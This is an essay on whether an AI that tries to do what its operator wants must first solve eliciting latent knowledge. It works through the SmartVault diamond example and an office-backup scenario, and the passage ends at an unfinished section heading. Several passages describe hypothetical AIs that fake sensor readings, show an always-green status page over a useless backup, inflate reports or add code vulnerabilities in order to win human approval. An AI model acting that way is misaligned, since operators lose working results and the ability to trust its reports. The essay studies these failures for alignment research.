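# Whether an AI that tries to do what its operator wants must first solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

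## Background: wants read de dicto, and two ways to translate for a human

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose aims fit those of the people they serve. Writers in the field disagree about how much the word "aligned" should cover. One of the narrower definitions is from Paul Christiano, a researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano 2018) calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The operator is whoever the AI serves, one person or many. Christiano called this property intent alignment when introducing a 2019 talk in *AI alignment landscape*, and the name is still used.

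In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a long account of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. Much of the difficulty is that the AI may model the world in terms no human uses, so its answers have to be translated into terms humans do use. H's wants are also in human terms, so an AI that tries to do what H wants seems to need a translation too, possibly the same one.

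### Trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano models A on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can still misread an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. The assistant might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't make the assistant unaligned, because Christiano uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. If an assistant has so little ability that it cannot recognise H or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether the two are aligned.

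In the example that settles the meaning, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this behaviour as aligned because A is trying to do what H wants, though it is wrong about what that is.

A could have asked H first. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI also tries to do what H would want when deciding whether to ask. It weighs how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying H would find the question. It can get this decision wrong, for instance by misjudging when H would tolerate an interruption, and so fail to ask something it should have asked.

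### De dicto and de re

Christiano says he intends the definition de dicto rather than de re. Philosophers of language use these Latin terms ("about what is said" and "about the thing") for an ambiguity that verbs like "believe", "seek" and "want" produce. A standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* takes from W. V. Quine, is the sentence "I want a sloop". On the de re reading, there is a particular sloop that the speaker wants. On the de dicto reading, the speaker wants what Quine called relief from slooplessness, and any sloop will do.

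Michael Nelson's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes several ways to make the distinction precise, and two of them help here. The first is scope, since "there is a sloop" stands outside the verb "want" in the de re reading and inside it in the de dicto reading. The second is substitution, since a true de re sentence stays true when one name for a thing replaces another, while a true de dicto sentence may not.

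Christiano's definition has the same two readings:

- **De re:** there is some act x such that H wants A to do x, and A is trying to do x.
- **De dicto:** A is trying to bring it about that A does whatever H wants A to do.

In the shop, x is buying oranges. A is not trying to buy oranges, so the first sentence is false. The second is true. The substitution test gives the same result. "What H wants" and "buy oranges" refer to the same act, yet replacing "what H wants" with "buy oranges" turns a true description of A's aim into a false one.

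Christiano grants that the de re reading is also defensible. He prefers the de dicto reading because the de re one is broader and includes many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. If A had to be right about oranges to count as aligned, every gap in A's knowledge of H's tastes would be an alignment problem.

Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What’s Right*, reviews a closely parallel dispute in moral philosophy about whether good people need "a desire to do what's right" de re or de dicto. The counterexample to the de re view is Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers honestly only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. What he wants to do is right, but he deserves no moral credit for it. An AI could likewise do what H wants for reasons that have nothing to do with H, and one would not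 want to rely on it once those reasons changed. Michael Smith objects to the de dicto view on the grounds that someone who cares about rightness as such, and not about the people affected, has made a fetish of it. That objection has much less force against an assistant, because its job is to care about what someone else wants as such.

Howard adds a third reading. Suppose that a Big Kahuna burger is by definition a burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce, and that Jules, who has never heard the name, craves a burger with those two ingredients but has no particular one in mind. It is still accurate to say that Jules wants a Big Kahuna burger. An AI might fit Christiano's sentence in this way. Training could leave it drawn to the features that make an outcome one H wants, without its ever representing the outcome as wanted by H. Christiano's de dicto reading excludes such an AI, and there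 is a practical reason to exclude it, because it would keep pursuing the old features if H came to want something else.

If A has only the de dicto aim of doing "whatever H wants", it cannot tell whether to get apples, get oranges or stay at home. To act on the aim, A has to work out which of the acts and outcomes in its own picture of the world fit that description.

### What "wants" leaves open

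Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise and expects a more precise concept to replace it eventually. One problem is the word "trying". Christiano thinks it is a mistake to say that a machine-learning system tries to achieve whatever objective its designers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise it.

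He describes "what H wants" as even more problematic than "trying". He sees clarifying the phrase, and turning it into something that could guide an AI's behaviour, as part of the alignment problem. Without more clarity, he writes, nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants.

Christiano clarified how broadly he meant the phrase in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on alignment for many years. Dai had found Christiano's earlier use of "alignment" ambiguous, and Christiano wrote the 2018 post partly in response. In the comments, Dai compared Christiano's usage with an older one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that had applied "aligned" to systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Dai suggested that, by that standard, doing what H wants would be a moderate degree of alignment, and working out and satisfying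 H's true or normative values would be a much higher one. Christiano replied that he saw no such gap. He said "truly" and "normatively" only add emphasis, because he was using "want" for "some hard-to-define idealization rather than some narrow concept".

Dai accepted the clarification but objected to the wording. In everyday speech, "want" and "values" usually refer to a person's current understanding of what they want, which Dai called interim values, and readers will keep understanding the words that way without an added adjective. Another commenter asked how Christiano would define the idealisation and mentioned one known candidate, what H would want in the limit of infinite intelligence, unlimited time to reason and complete information. In a separate discussion with Dai, Christiano had tried something similar for an AI with infinite computing power and perfect information about its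 operator. He said such an AI would be aligned if its decisions were optimal by the operator's preferences. He put "preferences" in curly brackets to stand for a concept not yet defined, which would include the operator's enlightened preferences, beliefs and way of making decisions.

Dai seems right about the ordinary meaning of the words, and the meaning affects how A could learn what H wants. If "want" meant H's present opinion, A could in principle find out by asking. But if it means an idealisation, what H wants is a latent variable, a fact that even H has to infer and may infer wrongly.

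A further complication is that people's wants are framed in their own concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thirsty man who believes that water quenches thirst and that H₂O is a kind of rat poison. He wants some water and does not want any H₂O. He does need H₂O, because replacing "water" with "H₂O" can change whether a statement about what he wants is true, but not whether a statement about what he needs is true. To bring him a drink, an assistant that thinks only in chemical formulas has to know that what he calls water is what it calls H₂O. It also has to respond tactfully to his fear of H₂O.

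### When the AI's concepts are not the operator's

A mind's ontology is the set of variables and concepts it uses to model the world. In the thirsty man's case, a one-line dictionary would be enough to translate between the two ontologies. Often no such dictionary exists because the concepts in one ontology do not correspond one to one with those in the other, which is called an ontology mismatch.

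Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe three sorts of mismatch. The textbook case comes from physics, where humans think of rigid bodies and fluids and an AI might think of atoms and the void. They consider this case useful for making up examples but not very likely in practice. An AI might also use higher-level abstractions than humans do. It could predict the long-run course of a society from principles about memes and sociology that never mention what any individual person believes or prefers, although humans would ask about those things. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's internal workings do not resemble anything a human would recognise as an abstraction. Researchers who looked inside the large language models of 2021 could recognise some of the structures but could not recognise a great deal else, and Christiano and colleagues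 thought later models might become harder to understand as they grew more capable.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) put this gap at the centre of its work. Its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning a mapping between the AI's world model and the human one.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the actuators against a skilled thief, so the owner leaves that to an AI.

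The core of the AI is a predictor. It takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and it outputs what the camera would show next if the vault carried out those actions. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a human to follow, but a human can look at the predicted video and say whether it looks good. The designers train a second model to imitate these ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

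The ratings depend only on the video, so a search over sufficiently clever plans may turn up one that gets the top rating by replacing the diamond with a convincing fake, or by making the camera show a diamond regardless of what is in the room. The owner could add more cameras and have them monitor one another. Christiano and colleagues think this would be sensible, but they are unwilling to rely on it because it may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also see something dangerously unstable in buying ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the machine that guards it.

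Their alternative uses the predictor's internal state. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond *because* someone has tampered with the camera, that state must reflect the tampering, and in that sense the predictor knows about it. The designers could therefore attach a reporter, an extra part that reads the internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to rule out the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions like this one, which already mean something to the human and have an unambiguous answer, and they call this restriction narrow elicitation.

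The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that humans can judge. A weak AI runs the vault, so humans can follow everything that happens, including occasional clumsy attempts at tampering. We train the reporter to give the same answers as the humans, and hope that it keeps answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over and humans can no longer follow what happens.

### Two reporters with the same score

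Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to compute. Christiano and colleagues examine this in a simplified case where the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached to those dependencies. Given the values of some nodes, the rules of probability determine how likely each possible value of the others is.

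The predictor's net contains a node for the action sequence, nodes for the first and second parts of the video, and a vast number of nodes for everything in between. These may be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and reads off the second part of the video. The human's net has the same video and action nodes but different ones in between. To label a training example, the human looks at both parts of the video and the actions, infers the remaining nodes, and answers the question from the relevant ones.

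One reporter that would do well in training is the direct translator, which converts the values that the predictor has inferred into values for the human's nodes. Suppose the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with the options "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, which records what is at that point. The direct translator searches these nodes for the diamond and checks which of the human's three options covers its location. It then answers the question as a human would if the human's nodes had these values.

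The other is the human simulator. From the predictor's net, it takes only the actions and the two parts of the video, the second of which is the predictor's forecast, and ignores everything else the predictor worked out about the room. It then runs the human's own inference on these inputs in a copy of the human's net and reports the result. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the direct translator gives the human's nodes the values that are right in light of everything the predictor has inferred, whereas the human simulator gives them the values that a person would arrive at from the video and the actions alone.

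Three cases show where they part company. The question each time is whether the diamond is in the room.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, by steps no human could follow | What looks like the diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

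Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. The first two rows are the kind of case that the training set contains. Both reporters match the labels exactly on these rows, so their losses are equal and the loss doesn't favor either one. The third row is the kind of case that the designers try to keep out of the training set. If one slipped in, its label would be wrong, and the direct translator would have a higher loss for answering truthfully than the human simulator would for reproducing the error. Every scheme for better feedback that Christiano and colleagues examined left some case in which a bad reporter did equally well.

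Christiano and colleagues accept the objection that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but reply that they want a training method that works in the worst case, whatever form the predictor takes. A predictor that reasons like a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so a method that fails on it does not meet their standard. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to obtain. Their reply is fair given their aim, but it means the argument shows only that training *may* produce a human simulator. How often it would do so in actual systems is an empirical question that a thought experiment about a vault cannot settle.

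### The two answers as formulas

Earlier in 2021 Christiano had written the same contrast in symbols, which make it easier to see exactly where the two ways of answering differ. The human's model of the world has four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- **S** is the set of trajectories. Each trajectory s is a complete course of events described in the human's concepts, for example which rigid objects there are and how they move over time.
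- **P** is a probability distribution over S. It records how likely the human thinks each trajectory is before seeing anything: cars are probably on the road, fish are probably in the ocean, and most things roughly obey Newton's laws.
- **Ω** is the set of possible observations, such as videos. A single observation is ω.
- **O** is a function that gives, for each trajectory s, the observation O(s) that it would produce.

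The AI's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). A prime marks the AI's version of each part. Ω has no prime because both parties watch the same camera.

Answer(q, p) is the correct reply in ordinary language to a question q when p is a probability distribution over the human's trajectories S. If q is "Is there a cat in the room?", the reply might be that there was one until recently but it has probably left. The correspondence c is a map from S′ to S that takes each course of events in the AI's terms to the same course of events in the human's terms. It might group small parts into whole objects, or sort plants by the human classification, so that a question about the number of trees in a garden has an answer.

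An idealised human, who makes no slips in reasoning, sees ω and answers as follows:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The expression P(s | O(s) = ω) is the human's probability distribution over trajectories after ruling out all those that would not have produced ω. The answer that Christiano wants from the AI is this one:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here the AI first does the inference in its own model. The map c then transfers the result to the human's model by moving the probability of each s′ to c(s′), and finally Answer puts it into words. IntendedAnswer is the direct translator and HumanAnswer is the human simulator.

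An AI that gives HumanAnswer is also translating, in a roundabout way. Christiano writes the roundabout route as an indirect mapping, c\*:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The function c\* takes a course of events in the AI's model and returns what a human would infer from what the camera would show. Its output is a probability distribution over S rather than a single trajectory. The two reporters differ only in that HumanAnswer uses c\* where IntendedAnswer uses c. Every s′ that the AI still considers possible produces the same ω, so c\* maps all of them to the same human conclusion.

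An example with invented numbers shows how big a problem the asterisk can be. Suppose the human and the AI both start by giving tampering a probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the diamond is always gone if there was tampering and always there if there wasn't. The video shows a diamond and has a faint flicker. In the human's model a flicker is noise, equally likely with or without tampering, so the human still puts the chance that the diamond is there at 99.9%. The AI's model includes the camera's electronics, and in that model the flicker appears in half of all tampered videos but only 1 in 10,000 of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability the AI gives tampering rises to 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0000999), or about 83%. For the same video, HumanAnswer is "almost certainly yes" and IntendedAnswer is "probably not".

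Christiano worried in 2021 that training might favour the worse answer because of simplicity, since training may tend towards whichever of two equally accurate rules is easier to specify. Both rules need the AI's model. IntendedAnswer also needs c, which could be very complicated, while HumanAnswer needs P and O. These add complexity too, but a human model of the world is roughly what one gets by searching for simple models that predict well, and there is no guarantee that c is simple in the same way. Christiano thought it quite plausible that HumanAnswer would be simpler, but he also said that the argument did not feel very solid and needed testing on worked examples.

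Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish the indirect mapping c\* from the correspondence c. Let REAL be a situation in which there is a cat in the room and FAKE one in which a hacked camera shows a video of a cat, and let REAL′ and FAKE′ be the same situations in the AI's model. The correspondence sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while the indirect mapping sends both to REAL. Now change FAKE′ slightly, so that the hack leaves a visible glitch. The result under c stays close to FAKE, but the result under c\* jumps from REAL to somewhere near FAKE because the human notices the glitch. A good translation should not jump like that, and Christiano hoped to turn this intuition into a training condition. He could not find a way, because it is hard to say what counts as a slight change inside a model we do not understand.

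Even c loses some information. If the AI models bacteria and the human does not, then c drops the bacteria and keeps only that Alice is sick, so the course of her sickness looks random to the human. Christiano at first expected this loss to be a severe problem. By 2021 he worried more about corrupted observations, where the human has the relevant concept but the answer is false.

### The question

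The owner of the SmartVault wants, in the owner's own words, a diamond kept safe, while A forecasts futures in its own terms, S′. To try to do what its operator wants, A has to sort those futures by whether they fit the want, and it could do so in two ways. It could sort by satisfaction, using something like c to pick out the futures in which the diamond is safe, or by judgement, using something like c\* to pick out the futures in which the operator, on seeing the video, would say it is safe. Under Christiano's de dicto definition, A can be wrong about apples and oranges and still be trying to do what H wants, but the definition leaves open whether an AI that sorts by judgement is making that sort of error or trying to do something else. ELK does not settle this either, because Christiano and colleagues chose plain facts about diamonds partly to avoid the complexity and possible incoherence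 of human values, and "what H wants" brings those back. The question is whether an AI that tries to do what its operator wants must already have the direct translation, so that intent alignment presupposes a solution to ELK, or whether it needs only something weaker.

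## Three points at which serving someone's wants calls for translation

Suppose H runs a small business and has asked A to take care of backups. H wants to get the files back if the office computer fails. Months later the computer fails, and H gets nothing back. A may have thought that H cared mostly about the storage bill, and deleted the old copies to save money. Or A may have known that H wanted a backup, but thought any second copy of a file counted as one, and kept the copies on the same disk as the originals. Or A may have understood all of this and correctly predicted that H would recover nothing, but gone ahead because H's status page would stay green and H would be happy with it.

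In each case H loses the same files, but A goes wrong at a different task. To learn the want, A must find out a fact about H's mind. To fix the reference, A must find what H's words and concepts correspond to in its own model. To judge the outcome, A must work out whether a plan's result satisfies the want. All three tasks require A to translate from its own terms into H's, and A could do each one as a direct translator or as a human simulator.

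| Task | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the want | Reads the want off A's model of H's mind | Predicts what H would say when asked |
| Fixing the reference | Finds the function of A's variables that matches H's concept | Finds the situations in which H would use the word |
| Judging the outcome | Checks whether the forecast future fits the want | Predicts whether H, on seeing the evidence, would say that it fits |

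Everything in the right-hand column is a prediction about H's behaviour, which is why trainers can check it.

### The three tasks in one formula

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, draw nearly the same distinctions in a mathematical model of a person who evaluates an AI. The person thinks in features, which are properties of a course of events that matter to them, such as how much the storage costs or whether the files are restorable. In letters that fit those used earlier, λᵢ(s) is the degree to which feature i is really present in the course of events s. The weight rᵢ is how much the person likes that feature. On seeing an observation ω, the person believes the feature to be present to degree εᵢ(ω). There are then two ways to score what happened:

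Satisfaction(s) = Σᵢ rᵢ · λᵢ(s)

Judgement(ω) = Σᵢ rᵢ · εᵢ(ω)

Learning the want means finding the weights r, which are the same in both lines. Fixing the reference means finding a version of the function λ that works on A's own courses of events s′. Judging the outcome means applying that version to whatever the plan would lead to. A human simulator uses ε instead of λ. If H cares only about restorability and sees a green page with nothing behind it, then λ is 0 and ε is 1, so satisfaction is 0 but judgement is 1.

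Lang and Forré give three reasons why we may not be able to skip all this by showing H each course of events and asking for a score. H may see only part of what happened. H may see all of it but be unable to tell whether a feature is present, such as whether an attempted proof is correct. And H may be unable to state the weights, even to themselves. The last difficulty is about H's wants, but the first two are about the world and would remain even if H's wants were perfectly clear to everyone.

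### Learning the want

In 2020, before the work on ELK, Christiano described a kind of fact that a model can use but that no one can extract from it. For example, a model might be trained to predict what Alice will say next. Its trainers can check each prediction against what she does say. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts, but the trainers can't check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" They can learn about this picture only indirectly, by asking the model what Alice would say in various circumstances.

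Christiano called such facts inaccessible information. On his informal definition, a fact is accessible if people can check it themselves with the help of other accessible facts, or if the simplest model that supplies accessible facts would supply it too. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow well may predict next month well without further training. Christiano thought such transfer was unreliable in general and unlikely for Alice's thoughts, because a model that represents them still needs extra machinery to put them into words.

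"What does H want?" is the same sort of question as "What is Alice thinking?" Suppose H asks for a nightly backup, having read that sensible businesses make one, but actually wants never to lose more than an hour's work. A human simulator reports that H wants the nightly backup, because that is what H would say, while a direct translator reports that H wants to lose no more than an hour's work.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates why it is hard to distinguish such answers through training. It describes a society that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. The society trains a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky, and the network predicts so well that it has presumably found something equivalent to the law of gravity. The society then trains the network to describe in words what makes the planets move. It can reward accurate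 predictions and short, plausible descriptions, but it can't reward descriptions for being true, because nobody knows the law. So it gets a network that is good at writing short descriptions that people find plausible.

A commenter on that essay objected that the network need not have found Newton's laws, because ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without them. Similarly, A might predict H's words from what people in H's position usually say, without representing H's wants. A direct translator would then have no representation of those wants to translate. A later section discusses whether "want" has any counterpart in A's model.

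H is a much easier case than the planets in one respect, though, because people can usually say what they want. The shopper who says "oranges" nearly always wants oranges, so a human simulator gets most everyday wants right. It does worse on the idealised wants that Christiano has in mind, since H can be wrong about those too.

### Fixing the reference

A may know that H wants restorable backups without knowing what those words correspond to in the world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models of the world, not of what they observe. For example, H looks at a status page but cares about whether the files could be restored, which H has to infer. Wentworth called the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. *The pointers problem distilled*, a short summary of his argument, describes the task as finding which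 functions (if any) of which variables in the world, or in someone else's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model. There may be no such function.

H's model might have a single variable, "restorable", with the values yes and no. A's model might have the contents of every block on the disk, the encryption key and who holds it, and the version of the program that wrote the files. A direct translator needs a function of these that returns "yes" when H could turn the blocks back into the right files in a time H would accept. Even this simple function depends a good deal on H, because it has to reflect which files matter to H and how long is too long. A human simulator picks out the situations in which H would say "restorable backup", such as those with a folder of about the right size and a recent date. The two agree as long as such folders contain what they seem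 to.

Computer backups are an easy example because engineers agree on what restoring a file involves. *The pointers problem distilled* takes a harder one from a follow-up to Wentworth's post. People use "depression" as a variable for a cluster of symptoms because it helps them predict how someone will feel and what might help. They then come to care about it for its own sake and want less depression in the world. An AI might model sleep, mood, brain chemistry and the links between them in great detail without having any single variable for depression. A human simulator would meet the want by convincing everyone that the patient had recovered. The AI could avoid that by adopting the cruder human model, but it would lose the benefit of what it understands about the illness.

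The summary recommends that the AI pursue human values using models that humans would judge to be good at tracking what humans care about. This seems right for ordinary expertise, where H can reasonably trust an engineer's verdict over H's own on whether a backup is restorable. But the recommendation depends on H judging well whose models to trust, and H could be wrong about that for the same reasons H could be wrong about the backup.

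A's model may contain nothing for H's word to refer to. This worry goes back to W. V. Quine, who pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation must nonetheless exist. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for every connection between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once its value is fixed. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if the value of hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it accounts for every connection between the observables and can be worked out from either one. The temperature of a gas is an example,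 because it can be measured in any small region of the gas and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

Bob's latent explains all of the connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine whatever they have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, then they have it in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂. Alice's latent can be a function of his in both cases only if each observable reveals it.

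The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand flips. Either batch alone nearly always reveals which side the coin favours, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is complete ignorance. It then follows from the theorem that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often.

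The theorem gives a fairly encouraging answer for backups. Let X₁ be the result of restoring the files on one machine and X₂ the result on another. Each result shows whether the backup can be restored, and beyond that they have little in common. If A and H agree on the probabilities of these results, then any latent that A uses to explain their connection must carry the information that H cares about. But if X₁ and X₂ are a status page's readings on two days, and the page is green whatever happens, neither reveals anything about the backup, and the theorem offers no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that H and A make the same predictions, which they won't where A foresees a trick that H does not. As Wentworth and Lorell note, the agents still have to find out which words go with which latents. A's model can contain the information even if A hasn't connected it to the word "backup".

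### Judging the outcome

Suppose now that A knows what H wants and has correctly matched "restorable" to its own variables. It still has to choose a plan. Let A's options be a full backup, a cheap backup, and a status page that always shows green with almost nothing behind it. Let its forecasts be these:

| Plan | Chance that the backup is restorable | Chance that H judges it fine |
|---|---|---|
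| Plan A: full backup | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Plan C: cheap backup | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Plan B: page that always shows green | 0.05 | 0.99 |

An AI that scores plans by satisfaction uses the middle column, and one that scores them by judgement uses the right-hand column. When only plans A and C are available, both choose plan A, so an auditor could not tell which column an AI was using, no matter how many such choices the auditor observed. When plan B is added, the AI that scores by satisfaction still chooses plan A, but the one that scores by judgement switches to plan B, which reduces H's chance of having a restorable backup from 95% to 5%.

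This can happen without any change in the AI's aims, if the AI merely thinks of plan B or becomes able to carry it out. H's judgement is a good guide to satisfaction among honest attempts at a backup, because H's impression of an honest attempt depends partly on how well it works. Under plan B, H's impression no longer depends on how well the backup works.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar case. An AI assistant is installing graphics drivers on a user's computer and can add an instruction that discards error messages. The installation fails in two runs, but only the first run's log shows an error. Someone who sees only the logs and takes a clean log as a good sign prefers the second run.

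For any course of events, Lang and colleagues define overestimation error as the amount by which the person's estimate exceeds the true value, and underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short. Here a restorable backup counts as 1 and an unrestorable one as 0, and H's verdict is scored in the same way. The two chances in the table for plan B are 94 percentage points apart, so H must be content with a useless backup at least 94% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where performance looks better than it is. Under plan A, underestimation is the larger error, and H distrusts a working backup at least 5% of the time. An AI that scores by judgement has a reason to reduce that figure as well, perhaps by filling the disk with reassuring reports that leave less room for the files. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse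 result to make a better impression.

The always-green page works like a broken instrument. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams at "no wind", and the AI learns of this. If its trainers score its answers against a different station, a capable AI ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. If they score its answers against the jammed gauge, the best answer is always "no wind", however hard the wind is blowing. H's verdict on plan B has the same defect as the jammed gauge, so an AI that scores plans by H's judgement aims for a good verdict even if the verdict is wrong.

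In the SmartVault example, no one disputes that the owner wants the diamond kept safe. The AI still has to work out what "diamond" refers to and judge the outcome. So ELK, as Christiano and colleagues posed it, covers two of the three tasks, but not learning what the owner wants.

### Which mistakes a question can repair

A could try to resolve all of this by asking H, but whether asking helps depends on which of them knows more about the matter. Friedl and colleagues point out that "latent" is relative, and that in ELK it means latent for the person asking the questions. H's want is latent for A, but H knows it fairly well, so asking H can correct A's mistakes about it. Restorability is latent for H, so A would be asking someone who knows less about it than A does.

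Two more invented numbers show the difference. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that H wants only the accounts backed up and a 30% chance that H wants the whole disk. A asks, "Which do you want?" H, who answers this question correctly 95% of the time, says, "The whole disk." By Bayes' rule, A's probability for the whole disk rises from 30% to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%. Now suppose A has carried out plan B and asks, "Are you content?" The page is green whether or not the backup is restorable, so H says yes with probability 0.99 in both cases. A learns only that H is content, which it had already predicted, and its probability that the backup is restorable stays at 5%.

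Mistakes about reference fall in between, because H knows the concept and A knows the variables. A can describe a case and ask whether it counts: "If I keep the copy on the same disk, is that a backup?" H says no, and A corrects its function. This works as long as H can follow the description, but it gets harder as the cases come to depend on variables H has no words for.

Before choosing plan B, A could also ask H, "Would you like a page that always shows green, with almost no backup behind it?" H would refuse. But to ask this, A must first judge the outcome as a direct translator would and report it honestly. If A instead describes plan B as it will look to H, "a backup with a clear status page", H will probably accept.

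H can do better by checking the fact directly. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. H can similarly check a backup by trying to restore the files. Suppose H does this with probability p before giving a verdict, and A cannot tell in advance when it will happen or fake the result. Plan B's judgement score is then 0.99 − 0.94p, and plan A's is 0.90 + 0.05p. Plan A scores higher once p exceeds 1/11, so testing about one backup in ten is enough to make even an AI that scores by judgement choose the full backup. The AI still aims at H's verdict, but the verdict is now a better measure of what H wants. Backups are easy to test, but H cannot use this method for outcomes that nobody can test, or that an AI could fake along with the test.

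The three tasks are less separate when A has to learn H's wants from H's verdicts, because H's mistake about an outcome can lead A to mistake what H wants. In an example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator rates four pieces of code for which four features matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. The evaluator believes that none of the pieces has one, so the ratings would be the same however much they liked or disliked vulnerabilities. An AI that infers from these ratings how much the evaluator values each feature may conclude that vulnerabilities are good and start adding them.

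The evaluator can remove the ambiguity by rating a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability they do notice, provided the AI knows what they believed about each piece. Asking the evaluator, "Do you want code that an attacker can break into?" would also remove it. Neither would alert the evaluator to the vulnerability in the code they have already approved.

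## Whether a mistranslation is an honest mistake or a failure of alignment

Christiano's definition excuses an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. It is less clear whether it also excuses an AI that gives H an always-green status page instead of a working backup because H will be happy with it. If it does not, A has to translate H's wants correctly before it can even try to serve them, and intent alignment seems to need a solution to ELK. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

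1. H's wants use H's concepts, and many of them concern facts that H cannot see.
2. To serve those wants, A must rank plans by whether the results would satisfy them.
3. A forecasts results in its own terms, so it needs a mapping from its model to H's concepts.
4. A mapping that predicts H's judgement fits the training evidence as well as a mapping that tracks the facts.
5. An agent that ranks plans by H's predicted judgement serves H's judgement and not H's wants, so it is not trying to do what H wants.
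6. Only a solution to ELK makes A use the mapping that tracks the facts.

If all six hold, nobody can reliably build an AI that tries to do what H wants without solving ELK first.

The first four premises are in print. Christiano and colleagues argue for them in the SmartVault case, Wentworth's pointers problem supports the first, and Friedl and colleagues have since proved a version of the fourth. Part of the fifth is also in print, since Christiano and colleagues note that designers who end up with a human simulator still face their original problem, an AI that gains by tampering with the sensors whenever this would fool a human. That point is about incentives and doesn't settle whether the AI has stopped *trying* to do what the owner wants. The rest of premise 5, the whole of premise 6 and the step from Christiano's definition to ELK are a reconstruction. Christiano and colleagues make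 a weaker claim, that a solution to ELK may be *enough*, with some other ideas, to construct a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise.

Christiano and colleagues also describe two ways to manage without a solution, each of which gives up a premise. Designers could avoid building AIs that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted consequences, which gives up premise 2. Christiano and colleagues worry that someone would build such AIs anyway if they worked well. Designers could also use only weaker AIs, on tasks that break down into pieces humans can check, and get those AIs to help find something better. H could then see the relevant facts, which gives up premise 1. Other people hope that ELK will turn out to be easy, because honesty on easy questions may carry over to hard ones. That would keep all the premises but make premise 6 easy to satisfy. Whether any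 of these approaches works depends on how the technology turns out, but premise 5 depends on what it means to try.

### A forged painting

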